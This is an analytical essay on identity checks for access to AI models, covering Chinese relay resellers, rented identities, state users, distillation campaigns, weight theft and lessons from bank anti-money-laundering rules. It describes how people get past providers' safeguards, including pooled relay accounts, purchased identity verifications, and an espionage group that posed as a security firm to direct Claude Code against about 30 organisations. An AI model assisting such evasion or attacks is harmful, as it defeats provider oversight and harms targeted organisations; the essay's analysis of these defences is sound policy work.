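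Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned its operator in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down its relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic also found that another account, which looked like a single user, was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

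Pooling also undermines the fourth condition, that knowing the identity helps to detect misuse. The provider sees many people's requests under one name, and one person's requests may be spread over several names. An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces can therefore have some of them spread across accounts without any extra effort. If a crime is discovered, the name on file may lead the police to someone other than the attacker, such as a student in Indonesia.

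Some criminals buy from this market. Anthropic found that a China-based network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps got its access through resellers. Other criminals use stolen access. After a series of break-ins at software companies, one intruder used a victim's stolen API key (the secret that identifies a paying customer) for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That customer could have passed every check Anthropic has.

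### How big the market is

The best count of relays comes from a scan of the internet by the security company Team Cymru. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days, and the total later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them, so about nine in ten would remain even if the most popular hosting company removed all of its relays.

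These are servers, though, not businesses or users, and one operator can run many. Team Cymru looked more closely at 304 relays in the United States and saw more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to them, or about 13 per relay. It could not read the prompts or answers. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they got back, which would fit large-scale automated use, but also ordinary programming, where the user's software sends the model long files and gets back a few changed lines.

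Other figures are less reliable. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, but it repeats a South Korean newspaper's account of The Information's reporting. Matt Lenhard, who tracks relays, counted 3.6 million visits a month to the ten busiest ones, in a passage quoted by the blogger skybrian, but many of those could be repeat visits by the same people. Individual services can be quite small. One that Okta examined had accidentally exposed its user count of 881.

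### What it costs to get past a check

| What the money is for | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A recruit's work on one account | About $1–2, plus about $1 for the recruiter | Cheng |
| Identity verification, at one online shop | $20, once | Cheng |
| Renting an account from the same shop | $80 or $180 a month, depending on the plan | Cheng |
| A ready-made account registered by an Indonesian | 350–2,400 yuan (about $50–360) | HK01 |
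| Access through a relay | 70–90% below the official price | Qian, Okta |

Cheng did not establish that the recruits worked for the shop that charged $20. If their pay is typical, however, less than a tenth of the fee goes to the person whose face is used, and the rest covers brokers, failed attempts and profit. The Indonesian site Siberaman found 28 listings from 16 sellers in November, and Cheng reports that prices for such offers started lower, at 65 yuan, or about $10. Siberaman couldn't confirm that any of the listings had led to a sale.

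A check deters a buyer when the price of passing it, plus the expected loss from bans, exceeds what access is worth to him. "Worth" here means the benefit beyond the subscription price and beyond what he could get from the next-best model. Spread over the life of an account, the cost is roughly:

extra cost per month ≈ (price of a new check + money lost in a ban) ÷ months an account lasts

At the shop that charges $20 for the check and $180 a month for the larger plan, each ban costs the buyer an average of $110 if bans come, on average, halfway through a paid month and there is no refund. That covers $90 of unused subscription and $20 for another check. It works out to about $18 a month if accounts last six months, or $110 a month if they last one.

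A hobbyist who values Claude at $50 a month more than the alternatives would give up on Claude if accounts lasted less than about two months, but a business owner probably wouldn't. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image generator with four employees, told Cheng that some of the problems he gives Claude would stump a programmer earning 50,000 yuan a month (about $7,500). Such a programmer costs about $340 per working day, so if Claude saves Liu one day of that work each month, he can afford to lose an account every month. A criminal who expects to extort thousands of dollars from a company can afford it too. The check is therefore most likely to deter the people with the least to gain, most of whom aren't dangerous.

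For the provider, finding rented accounts quickly matters more than making the check harder to pass. In the example with monthly bans, doubling the price of the check raises the buyer's cost from $110 to $130, while halving the life of an account doubles it to $220.

This calculation largely doesn't apply to relay customers. If ten of them share an account, the $20 check costs each of them $2, and when Anthropic bans the account, the relay moves them to another one. They also often pay less than honest customers do. Qian found a usual price of one yuan (about 15 cents) for a dollar's worth of Claude. Operators can charge so little because they collect promotional credits, divide flat-rate subscriptions between several users and, in some cases, pay with stolen cards. Qian could not determine how much of the supply comes from that kind of fraud.

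At such prices, Claude competes even with China's own models. According to a forum post from mid-2026, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a well-regarded relay charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while the official price for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was $4.20. These figures, like Qian's and Okta's, predate the wave of ID checks that Russian users reported in October, so relay prices may have risen since.

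### Signs that the checks bite

Liu has had nearly 20 Claude accounts banned, some he opened himself and some he bought. For a long time he just replaced them. Then Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, and it traced a fault in his product that Claude had not been able to explain. He has since added three Gemini accounts and told Cheng that if he loses another Claude account, he might spend the money on Gemini instead.

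Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher who had already lost two accounts, paid an online reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a new one. When he first tried to log in, somebody had already changed the password. The shop offered a refund after he complained publicly, but he was still waiting for it when Cheng's article appeared. He is not known to have tried a court or a card company. Sellers promise buyers little. One that HK01 found guaranteed only the first login. Another warned that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the check, and that there would be no refund.

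Some users switch to another provider after a single ban. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Anthropic's programming tool in the week after the company announced its ID checks in April, and had switched to OpenAI's by the weekend. He didn't know whether the new checks were the cause. Anthropic also uses other detection systems, so it is hard to say how many bans the ID check caused. Some people are never asked to verify their identity, including Qian, who mentions that she could still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location).

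The bans seem to make Claude less reliable and more expensive for people in China who want their own account. Driving them to Gemini or OpenAI counts for Anthropic as enforcing its rules, but it does little to prevent misuse, because those models are about as capable. Lenhard suspects that the abuse will move elsewhere as more companies introduce identity checks, though he calls this a hunch.

Rented identities are also less useful for the most sensitive tools. A villager's identity card can open an ordinary account, but it would not get the buyer into the upper levels of OpenAI's or Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes, which are mainly for approved organisations. Resellers may be trying to get around this. DT Next reports that some have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. Such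 a contract still doesn't give approval for restricted tools. Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic published for December 2025 to August 2026 involved its most capable class of models, and that was a case of distillation, but these are just the cases that Anthropic caught and chose to describe.

### What buyers get for their money

A relay's customers can't see which model answers their questions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research centre, investigated this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 unofficial services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them in depth, with eight models each. For each model on each service, they sent a set of questions and compared the style of the answers with that of answers from a library of known models.

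In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the model that the service was selling. When the researchers tested their method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, so error alone would explain less than one of the 11. Two services sold GPT-5 but gave answers resembling those of a small open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. A few mismatches favoured the customer, because the service apparently supplied a newer model than the one it sold. A service's price did not predict its quality.

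In the audit's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on questions from a US medical licensing exam through Google's official service and about 37% through the three unofficial ones. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the unofficial services' answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in style. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these services ran the real model with less reasoning to save money. The audit didn't cover any Claude models, so nobody can infer from its figures how often Claude relays cheat. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote the paper.

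Some relays charge for a frontier model but supply a much weaker one. An attacker who is cheated this way has, in a sense, failed to get past the check, and he may not notice on easy tasks. But a careful attacker could compare the relay's answers with the real model's, and some websites already test relays for swapped models.

Relay operators can also read everything that passes through their servers. For a programmer, that may include an employer's source code and internal documents. Several Chinese developers have said that the cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers, and that the real profit comes from selling these logs. Buyers could use them to train other models, or for fraud and blackmail. Qian could not verify that operators sell logs systematically, or to whom. She did find collections of Claude's answers circulating online with no clear origin, some of which may have come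 from relays. (The next section deals with AI companies that collect such answers on purpose.)

The people who rent out their identities take a different risk, and for much less benefit. Someone who has a recruit's documents and a recording of her face could use them to open a bank account, take out a loan or make a deepfake, and she would have to explain it. Neither Qian nor Cheng documents this happening to anyone recruited for a Claude account, but recruits can't prevent it once they have handed the material over. Bagong Suyanto, a sociologist at Airlangga University, told Cheng that Indonesians who do informal work often ask few questions about who is paying, especially when the sum is small. The student who brought in about 20 recruits didn't know the name of the business behind the work or where it was based.

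## Why are states harder to screen out than other users?

Identity checks work worse against states than against almost anyone else. The brokers in the previous section had to find people willing to lend out their identity cards, but a government can issue its own. It can also run an unprofitable front company for years, and foreign police are unlikely to arrest its officials for lying on a form. In most of the known cases, though, the people working for the state didn't need these advantages to get an account.

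### What a state has that a broker lacks

Each advantage breaks at least one of the five conditions that a check depends on.

| Advantage | Condition it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Power to issue documents | The identity is real | The passport is genuine, but the person named on it doesn't exist |
| Front companies | The customer checked is the one using the model | A registered firm passes the check for an agency behind it |
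| Recruited insiders | The same, or control of access | An employee of an approved customer shares access, or an employee of the AI company copies the weights |
| Intrusion skills | The same two | The state takes over a verified account or steals the weights |
| Money | Control of access | The state buys enough hardware to run the largest open-weight models itself |
| Its own models | No adequate substitute | A refused agency uses a domestic model |
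| Protection from foreign police | Knowing the identity deters misuse | The name on file belongs to someone nobody can arrest |

The power to issue identity documents may give a state only limited help in passing these checks, because a government can normally issue passports only for its own country. Forgery-detection software will find no signs of forgery in a genuine passport, but Anthropic doesn't serve China or Russia, so a passport from either may attract attention. A Russian government agency would do better to recruit someone from a supported country who has a real address and history.

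Front companies are a bigger problem, because the most capable cybersecurity tools go mainly to approved organisations. A business check can confirm that a firm exists and identify its directors. A shell company with no staff or clients might look suspicious, but a state can afford to run a working company whose engineers don't know who funds it.

If a state recruits an insider, the name, employer and job that the provider verifies are all real. A state with hacking skills does not need to apply at all, because it can take over the account of someone who has already passed the checks. Several states have such skills. In August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were running a sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world.

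States differ most in their ability to use a model of their own as a last resort. Chinese developers publish some of the best open-weight models, so China's agencies lose little when an American company refuses them access, except when they attempt the hardest attacks. North Korea has no comparable AI industry, but it can download the same Chinese models as everyone else.

### How companies caught state users

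*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions per target. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but didn't publish technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution.

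The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. BlueDot Impact worried about this kind of case, in which an attacker poses as a defender. The group needed no false papers, because Anthropic didn't start asking selected users for an ID until the following year. Anthropic's monitoring picked up suspicious activity in mid-September, and the company spent about ten days tracing and banning accounts and warning the targets. Under a vetting programme, the group would at least have been asked for evidence of its security work, and might have had to set up a front or steal somebody's account.

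North Korea's remote workers show that a state's agents can pass an identity check. The US government says that North Korea places thousands of IT workers at foreign companies under false or borrowed names and takes much of their pay. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired one in 2024 and described it in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. The company held four video interviews and ran a background check, which found no problems because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the new employee's laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. The company shared its findings with the FBI and the security firm Mandiant, which helped it identify the worker as North Korean.

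In a larger case, an Arizona woman, Christina Chapman, kept company laptops at her home so that employers would think their remote workers were in the United States. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, got workers into 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025, but the authorities could not punish the people who ran the scheme from abroad.

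Employers usually learn far more about an applicant than an AI company learns from a passport and a selfie, because they speak to the person, look at their work and stay in contact for months. North Korean workers have deceived employers anyway, so a five-minute check on a phone probably won't stop them either. AI also makes this deception easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes North Korean operators who used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and then do the job, even though some could barely program or write professional English without it.

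Other AI companies have found state users mostly by recognising groups they already knew. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-linked hacking groups that Microsoft was already tracking, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, with Iran and China the heaviest users. In those years the groups mostly wanted help with research, translation and code. What users ask for can also suggest a link to a state. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked for help with plans to monitor social media.

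None of these reports describes an identity check exposing an operation. This is limited evidence against checks, because most of the accounts had probably never faced one, and a group turned away at enrolment wouldn't appear in a report about misuse. The cases show that companies can detect state users by their activity, even when the names on the accounts are false.

### Distillation by Chinese companies

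The largest known evasions of Anthropic's rules came from companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that this campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts.

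| Company accused | Exchanges | What Anthropic says gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's published product plans |
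| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | A resemblance to the earlier campaigns |

Metadata here means the technical details sent with a request, other than its text. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and, in some cases, got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms.

A provider looking at one account at a time could easily have missed all this. If Alibaba's alleged accounts were active throughout the 45 days, they averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which is normal for a programmer, but about 640,000 a day in total. The prompts could look harmless too. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

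Anthropic responded to the first three campaigns by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. In April it also began asking some users for ID. The Alibaba campaign, if the accusation is right, started that same month and was larger than the other three combined. If so, selective checks left enough room for millions of exchanges. It's unclear whether ID checks failed, because reports of the letter don't give the number of accounts that had to pass a check.

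Getting fraudulent accounts through identity checks would cost little, even on a large scale. Anthropic found one relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. At the $20 per verification that one online shop charged, getting them all through would cost about $400,000. That is less than 1% of the cost of training GPT-4, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put at more than $100 million. If bans forced the network to replace every account each month, the bill would rise to about $4.8 million a year, which a large technology company could still pay.

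Finding enough people might be harder than finding the money. The Indonesian student in the previous section recruited about 20 others, so 20,000 accounts would take a thousand recruiters like her. A rule that each person can verify only one account, such as OpenAI's, would therefore hinder a distiller more than a higher price. The provider would also be more likely to notice the scheme, because so many recruits would be hard to keep quiet.

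#### What the US government alleges

The White House made its own accusation in April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The memo described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios promised to warn American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

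On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies Anthropic had named. It alleges that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It also lists signs of such campaigns: the accounts have similar registration and payment details, switch models often, and may reach their usage limits at once instead of building up gradually. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

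Some of the evidence used to identify the early campaigns may be disappearing. The advisory describes systems that automatically strip identifying metadata from requests and switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Payments and behaviour are harder to disguise, because a distiller has to pay for the accounts and ask many useful questions.

The agencies also recommend that providers quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. This could work even against an account that has passed every identity check, and a distiller who doesn't notice would train on the worse answers. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The customer could not appeal either, unlike someone who is told they failed an ID check.

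#### What the companies and Beijing reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless. It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use and accused the US of double standards, since American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). American companies distil their own models, and Anthropic accepts that the method is legitimate. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's argument doesn't address.

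The companies have said little. The Next Web got no response from any of the six. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek had earlier said it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, in a statement quoted in a news report reposted on longform.social.

In July, Kratsios wrote that the US had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business division, had denied such rumours the day before and attributed the model's performance to original changes in its architecture and training.

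The public evidence on whether Moonshot AI distilled Claude to build Kimi K3 is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That fits distillation, but a model might also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the open web. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for the US government's claim. A pseudonymous commentator quoted in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* objected to the timing, claiming that Moonshot was testing K3 internally before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil.

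I don't find the timing decisive, because a developer can add distilled data late in training. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But distillation probably can't explain all of K3's ability. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who sharply criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation alone could not have produced its performance.

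If the accusation is even partly true, anyone whom Anthropic refuses can now download a model that learned from Claude, because Moonshot published K3's weights. Evading Anthropic's check would then have weakened both the third condition (the person checked is the user) and the fifth (a refused user has no adequate substitute).

#### Are these companies acting for the state?

The September advisory says only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that it presents no direct evidence that the government directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice. The companies also had their own commercial reason, since distillation is cheaper than doing all the research themselves.

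An article in Just Security argues that the distinction between companies and the state may not protect the US, because China's policy of military-civil fusion could carry extracted abilities into its military and intelligence systems. This argument concerns what could happen later, and it applies to Chinese models whether or not their developers used distillation. The distinction still matters for identity checks, because an exposed company can lose customers, investors and access to American technology, while an intelligence service expects accusations and continues despite them.

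### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can remove its safeguards. Customer checks cannot prevent this, because the thief never becomes a customer. A state might also keep its copy secret, unlike the person who put LLaMA on BitTorrent, so the developer might not learn of the theft.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public assessment, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. The fifth is meant to withstand the best efforts of the most capable states. RAND concluded that developers could not yet reach it and would need years of work and help from governments. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but explicitly excluded state programmes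 that specifically target the company. Developers have presumably improved their defences since then, but attackers also have better AI tools.

An employee can steal from a company without breaking in. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. He took documents, not model weights. Google knew who he was, and it started investigating after learning that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing.

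The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A closed model as large as Kimi K3 would take up about 1.5 TB. If the company limited data leaving the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying out the whole model would take nearly five months. Anthropic introduced such a limit in 2025 but didn't publish the rate. As with accounts, defenders watch for behaviour that ordinary work wouldn't produce.

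None of the distillation accusations involves stolen weights. Theft may still be difficult, or renting accounts may be so cheap that nobody needs to steal. In the second case, better identity checks could make theft more attractive to a state, so a developer that tightens its checks should also strengthen the security of its weights.

### What a check still achieves against a state

Feldman and colleagues accept that customer checks can't fully stop well-resourced states, and think the checks are most useful for deterring people who act alone. But they think checks also make misuse more expensive and easier to trace, and that banks' experience shows ways to detect even powerful actors hidden behind complicated ownership. Banks can do this partly because they have years of records to compare. AI companies have shorter records, though they see much more of what their customers are doing.

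Delaying a state helps when its targets can use the time. If a state has to spend three months building a credible front company before it can get a restricted cyber model, defenders have three more months to fix the flaws that the model can find. By then an open-weight model may have closed much of the gap with the restricted one, so the state would gain less of an advantage for its effort. The benefit of delay is smaller if the state set up its front companies years ago, as a patient intelligence service might.

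A more reliable benefit of identity checks is the evidence they provide. An account opened with an email address gives investigators little to compare, while a verified account gives them an identity document, a photo of a face and usually a payment record. They might find one recruit's selfie on two accounts, or a payment card shared by a hundred supposed strangers. Investigators can combine these leads with traffic patterns, and the leads are more useful if companies share them. Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange information about distillation attempts. The name on an account may be a recruit's, though, so investigators should treat it as a lead rather than proof of who is behind the account.

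The same evidence can support sanctions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to have improperly used American models' answers for training. Under such a law, the government would have to show who was behind the accounts. A company that had paid thousands of people to pass ID checks for it would also struggle to argue that it broke the rules by accident.

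Sanctions would probably influence Alibaba more than they would a military hacking unit. Alibaba's shares in New York fell by more than 3% on the day reporters revealed Anthropic's letter.

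## How much misuse can identity checks prevent?

Nobody has publicly measured how much AI misuse identity checks prevent. Banks have the longest experience with the fourth condition, that knowing a customer's identity helps to detect or deter misuse. Combining this condition with the other four using simple arithmetic suggests that checks could work fairly well against people who can't get a suitable model elsewhere, but badly against most others.

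### How much criminal money banks stop

In banking, the usual measure of success against money laundering is the share of criminal money that authorities seize, and that share is tiny. UN News (2011) reported a United Nations estimate that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities were seizing or freezing much less than 1% of illicit flows. In the European Union, authorities seized or froze 2.2% of criminal money between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, according to Statewatch's *Crime pays well says Europol report* (2016). Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) gives Pol's dollar amounts as about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

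These are rough estimates, since nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* notes that most member states didn't collect central statistics on what they seized, and Pol warns that the data are too poor for definitive findings.

The amount of money seized can also be a misleading measure of how well the rules work. Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out in *Anti-Money Laundering* that rules that deterred most crime would leave little money to seize, while a useless system could seize large sums because there was so much crime. They have "no doubt" that the American system deters some crime, though they think it falls far short of what it could do. However, most of their evidence concerns investigations and sanctions, so it shows that the system helps catch people but doesn't show how many it deters.

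One episode suggests that people respond to the risk of discovery. From 2009 the US tax agency (IRS) offered lower penalties to taxpayers who disclosed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 came forward and paid over $11 billion, which shows how much the system had missed until then. Many presumably came forward because they feared the agency would find them anyway.

Judge and Kashyap also note that criminals had more reason to move money through other businesses, such as money transmitters, as US authorities watched banks more closely. Congress extended the rules to those businesses in 1994. AI companies face a similar problem, but Congress can't extend identity checks in the same way to a model on someone's own computer.

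### What the police get from the banks

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that American financial institutions spend $59 billion a year on compliance and file 28.7 million reports, which led the IRS to open only about 275 criminal investigations in 2025. Critics of the American system often cite these figures.

The last number leaves out a lot. The IRS had not yet published how many investigations it opened that year, so Anthony used an average of earlier years. The rest of the calculation appears to be:

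2,631 investigations × 11.7% begun from a bank report × 89.3% of those begun from a suspicious activity report ≈ 275

This figure excludes cases that began with a report of a large cash transaction, which would bring the total to about 308. It also excludes all other agencies' cases and those in which a report helped after the investigation had started. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 5,957 FBI arrests of people "tied to" the reports. About three-quarters of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of cash transactions above $10,000, rather than reports of suspicious activity.

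The official figures, in turn, make the system look better than it is. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* shows that 88.6% of its new investigations had a report associated with the main suspect, but that doesn't mean the report was useful. The head of its criminal investigators calls such data "often the first signal" of wrongdoing, according to the IRS (2026), although only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. In FinCEN's own survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads, but according to a footnote, low response rates may make the results less useful.

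Better evidence comes from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that police had used FinCEN's main portal to look at only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed over ten years. A law passed in 2020 required the government to publish how often the reports lead to arrests and convictions. Anthony told Congress in May 2026 that the government still hadn't done so.

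Anthony's best argument is that the reports seem to help mostly after the police already suspect someone, when they could get a warrant for the bank's records. That is a strong objection to reporting millions of customers in advance, but a weaker one to identifying them, because a warrant won't reveal much if the bank doesn't know whose account it is. Anthony says a former FinCEN director once asked the FBI what it did with the data, and learned that it was a good source of verified names and addresses. Anthony thinks this makes the database about as useful as a phone book, but a verified name and address would give the police a good start in finding out who used an AI account in an attack.

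The 11 banks whose costs the GAO studied also spent, on average, 29% of their compliance budgets on verifying customers' identities and 28% on reporting. An AI company could therefore copy the identity checks and report sparingly. It can also read a request and refuse it immediately, whereas a bank sees a payment but usually not what it is for.

### Two people, one prompt

The Cato Institute has also published an essay against broad KYC requirements for AI. It divides the case for them into eight premises:

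- People are generally free to do business without keeping records for the government.
- Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.
- Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate.
- Knowing more about customers allows timely enforcement.
- Companies can tell precisely when a customer makes a risky transaction.
- They won't collect unnecessary information, or at least won't misuse it.
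- Detection leads to enforcement.
- Enforcement serves the common interest.

Cato accepts the first and disputes the others, using a hypothetical rule that makes AI companies monitor customers who do "cyber-related" work.

In Cato's central example, a tester hired by a rural hospital to look for weaknesses and a member of a ransomware gang send a model identical prompts, asking it to map a network's exposed services. If the AI company asks them what they are doing, the tester will tell the truth and the gang member will lie. Cato concludes that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

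Identical prompts are also the main reason to want KYC, as in the earlier example of the stranger who asks for an exploit. Cato's objection works against a questionnaire, but less well against evidence that a liar can't easily make up. The AI company could phone the hospital to confirm that it hired the tester, or restrict the tester's account to the hospital's own network. The gang would then need someone inside the hospital before it could get help with breaking in. It could still steal the tester's login or set up a real security firm, so the check would only make the attack harder. For something as routine as mapping a network, the gang could use an open-weight model instead.

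Cato also argues that "cyber-related" has no clear boundary. The term could cover installing routine updates, and companies that feared penalties would report every borderline case. This is a good argument against a legal duty of that kind. The programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid the problem because customers apply when they want something unavailable to ordinary accounts, so nobody has to classify everyone's work.

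Cato wants governments to test heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and better security before they turn to KYC. Better security helps regardless of who the attacker is, but heavier penalties do little against attackers whom the police can't identify. Governments could do all of this alongside KYC, but Cato is right that nobody has rigorously tested the options, including KYC.

Cato notes that American subpoenas have little force abroad, and expects agencies to pursue start-ups instead of difficult foreign cases. An AI company can at least close an account without waiting for a court, whereas a bank's report achieves little until an investigator acts on it. Cato also warns that compliance costs would favour the largest AI companies and push customers towards open-weight models, and there is no equally good answer to these warnings. The next section covers Cato's concern that the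 records could show attackers where thousands of firms are vulnerable.

The Institute for Law & AI is more favourable to oversight. It argues that governments shouldn't avoid carefully designed monitoring and reporting of AI misuse, and that American law already has similar arrangements. That may answer some of the legal objections, but it doesn't show that such a system would catch many criminals.

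Cato makes an exception for AI companies that give a small group of partners early access to their most capable systems, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Cato mainly objects to a broad legal requirement, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs for its vetted programmes.

### Why screening everyone produces mostly false alarms

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. It screens its users with a system that flags 90% of malicious users and only 0.5% of honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, and the system is probably better than any real one. The system would flag 900 malicious users and about 500,000 honest ones, so only about one in 560 of those flagged would be malicious.

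If staff spent ten minutes on each case, the review would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. The company could instead ask every flagged user for an ID. The best product in the government test described earlier had a false rejection rate of 10.5%. At that rate, about 52,500 honest people would fail at the first attempt, while a malicious user with a rented identity might pass.

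The system would have to flag no more than one in about 110,000 honest users for half of the flagged users to be malicious. It is more realistic to require a second, independent sign of misuse. If that sign is as accurate as the first, 810 malicious users and about 2,500 honest ones will show both, so roughly one in four of the users still flagged will be malicious. A verified identity can supply such a sign, for instance if the user's face matches a banned user's or the user's stated employer doesn't exist. If the first filter reacts to the word "exploit", a second filter that reacts to the same word would add much less, because it would make the same mistakes.

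Identity checks work much better in small programmes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted cybersecurity model and 50 of them are malicious, a higher share because the tool attracts attackers. The same system flags 45 malicious applicants and about 50 honest ones, few enough for staff to examine each application properly and phone the applicant's employer.

### Making a ban last

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it. The staff saw no credible and imminent plan for violence, so they didn't tell the police. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return also missed a second account held by the attacker, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name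 became public.

If OpenAI had required ID and allowed each person only one account, the attacker would have needed somebody else's documents to open the second account. But an ID check wouldn't have helped staff decide whether to call the police. OpenAI has since changed its criteria and says it would now refer the first account to the police. The letter also doesn't show that losing access to ChatGPT would have prevented the attack.

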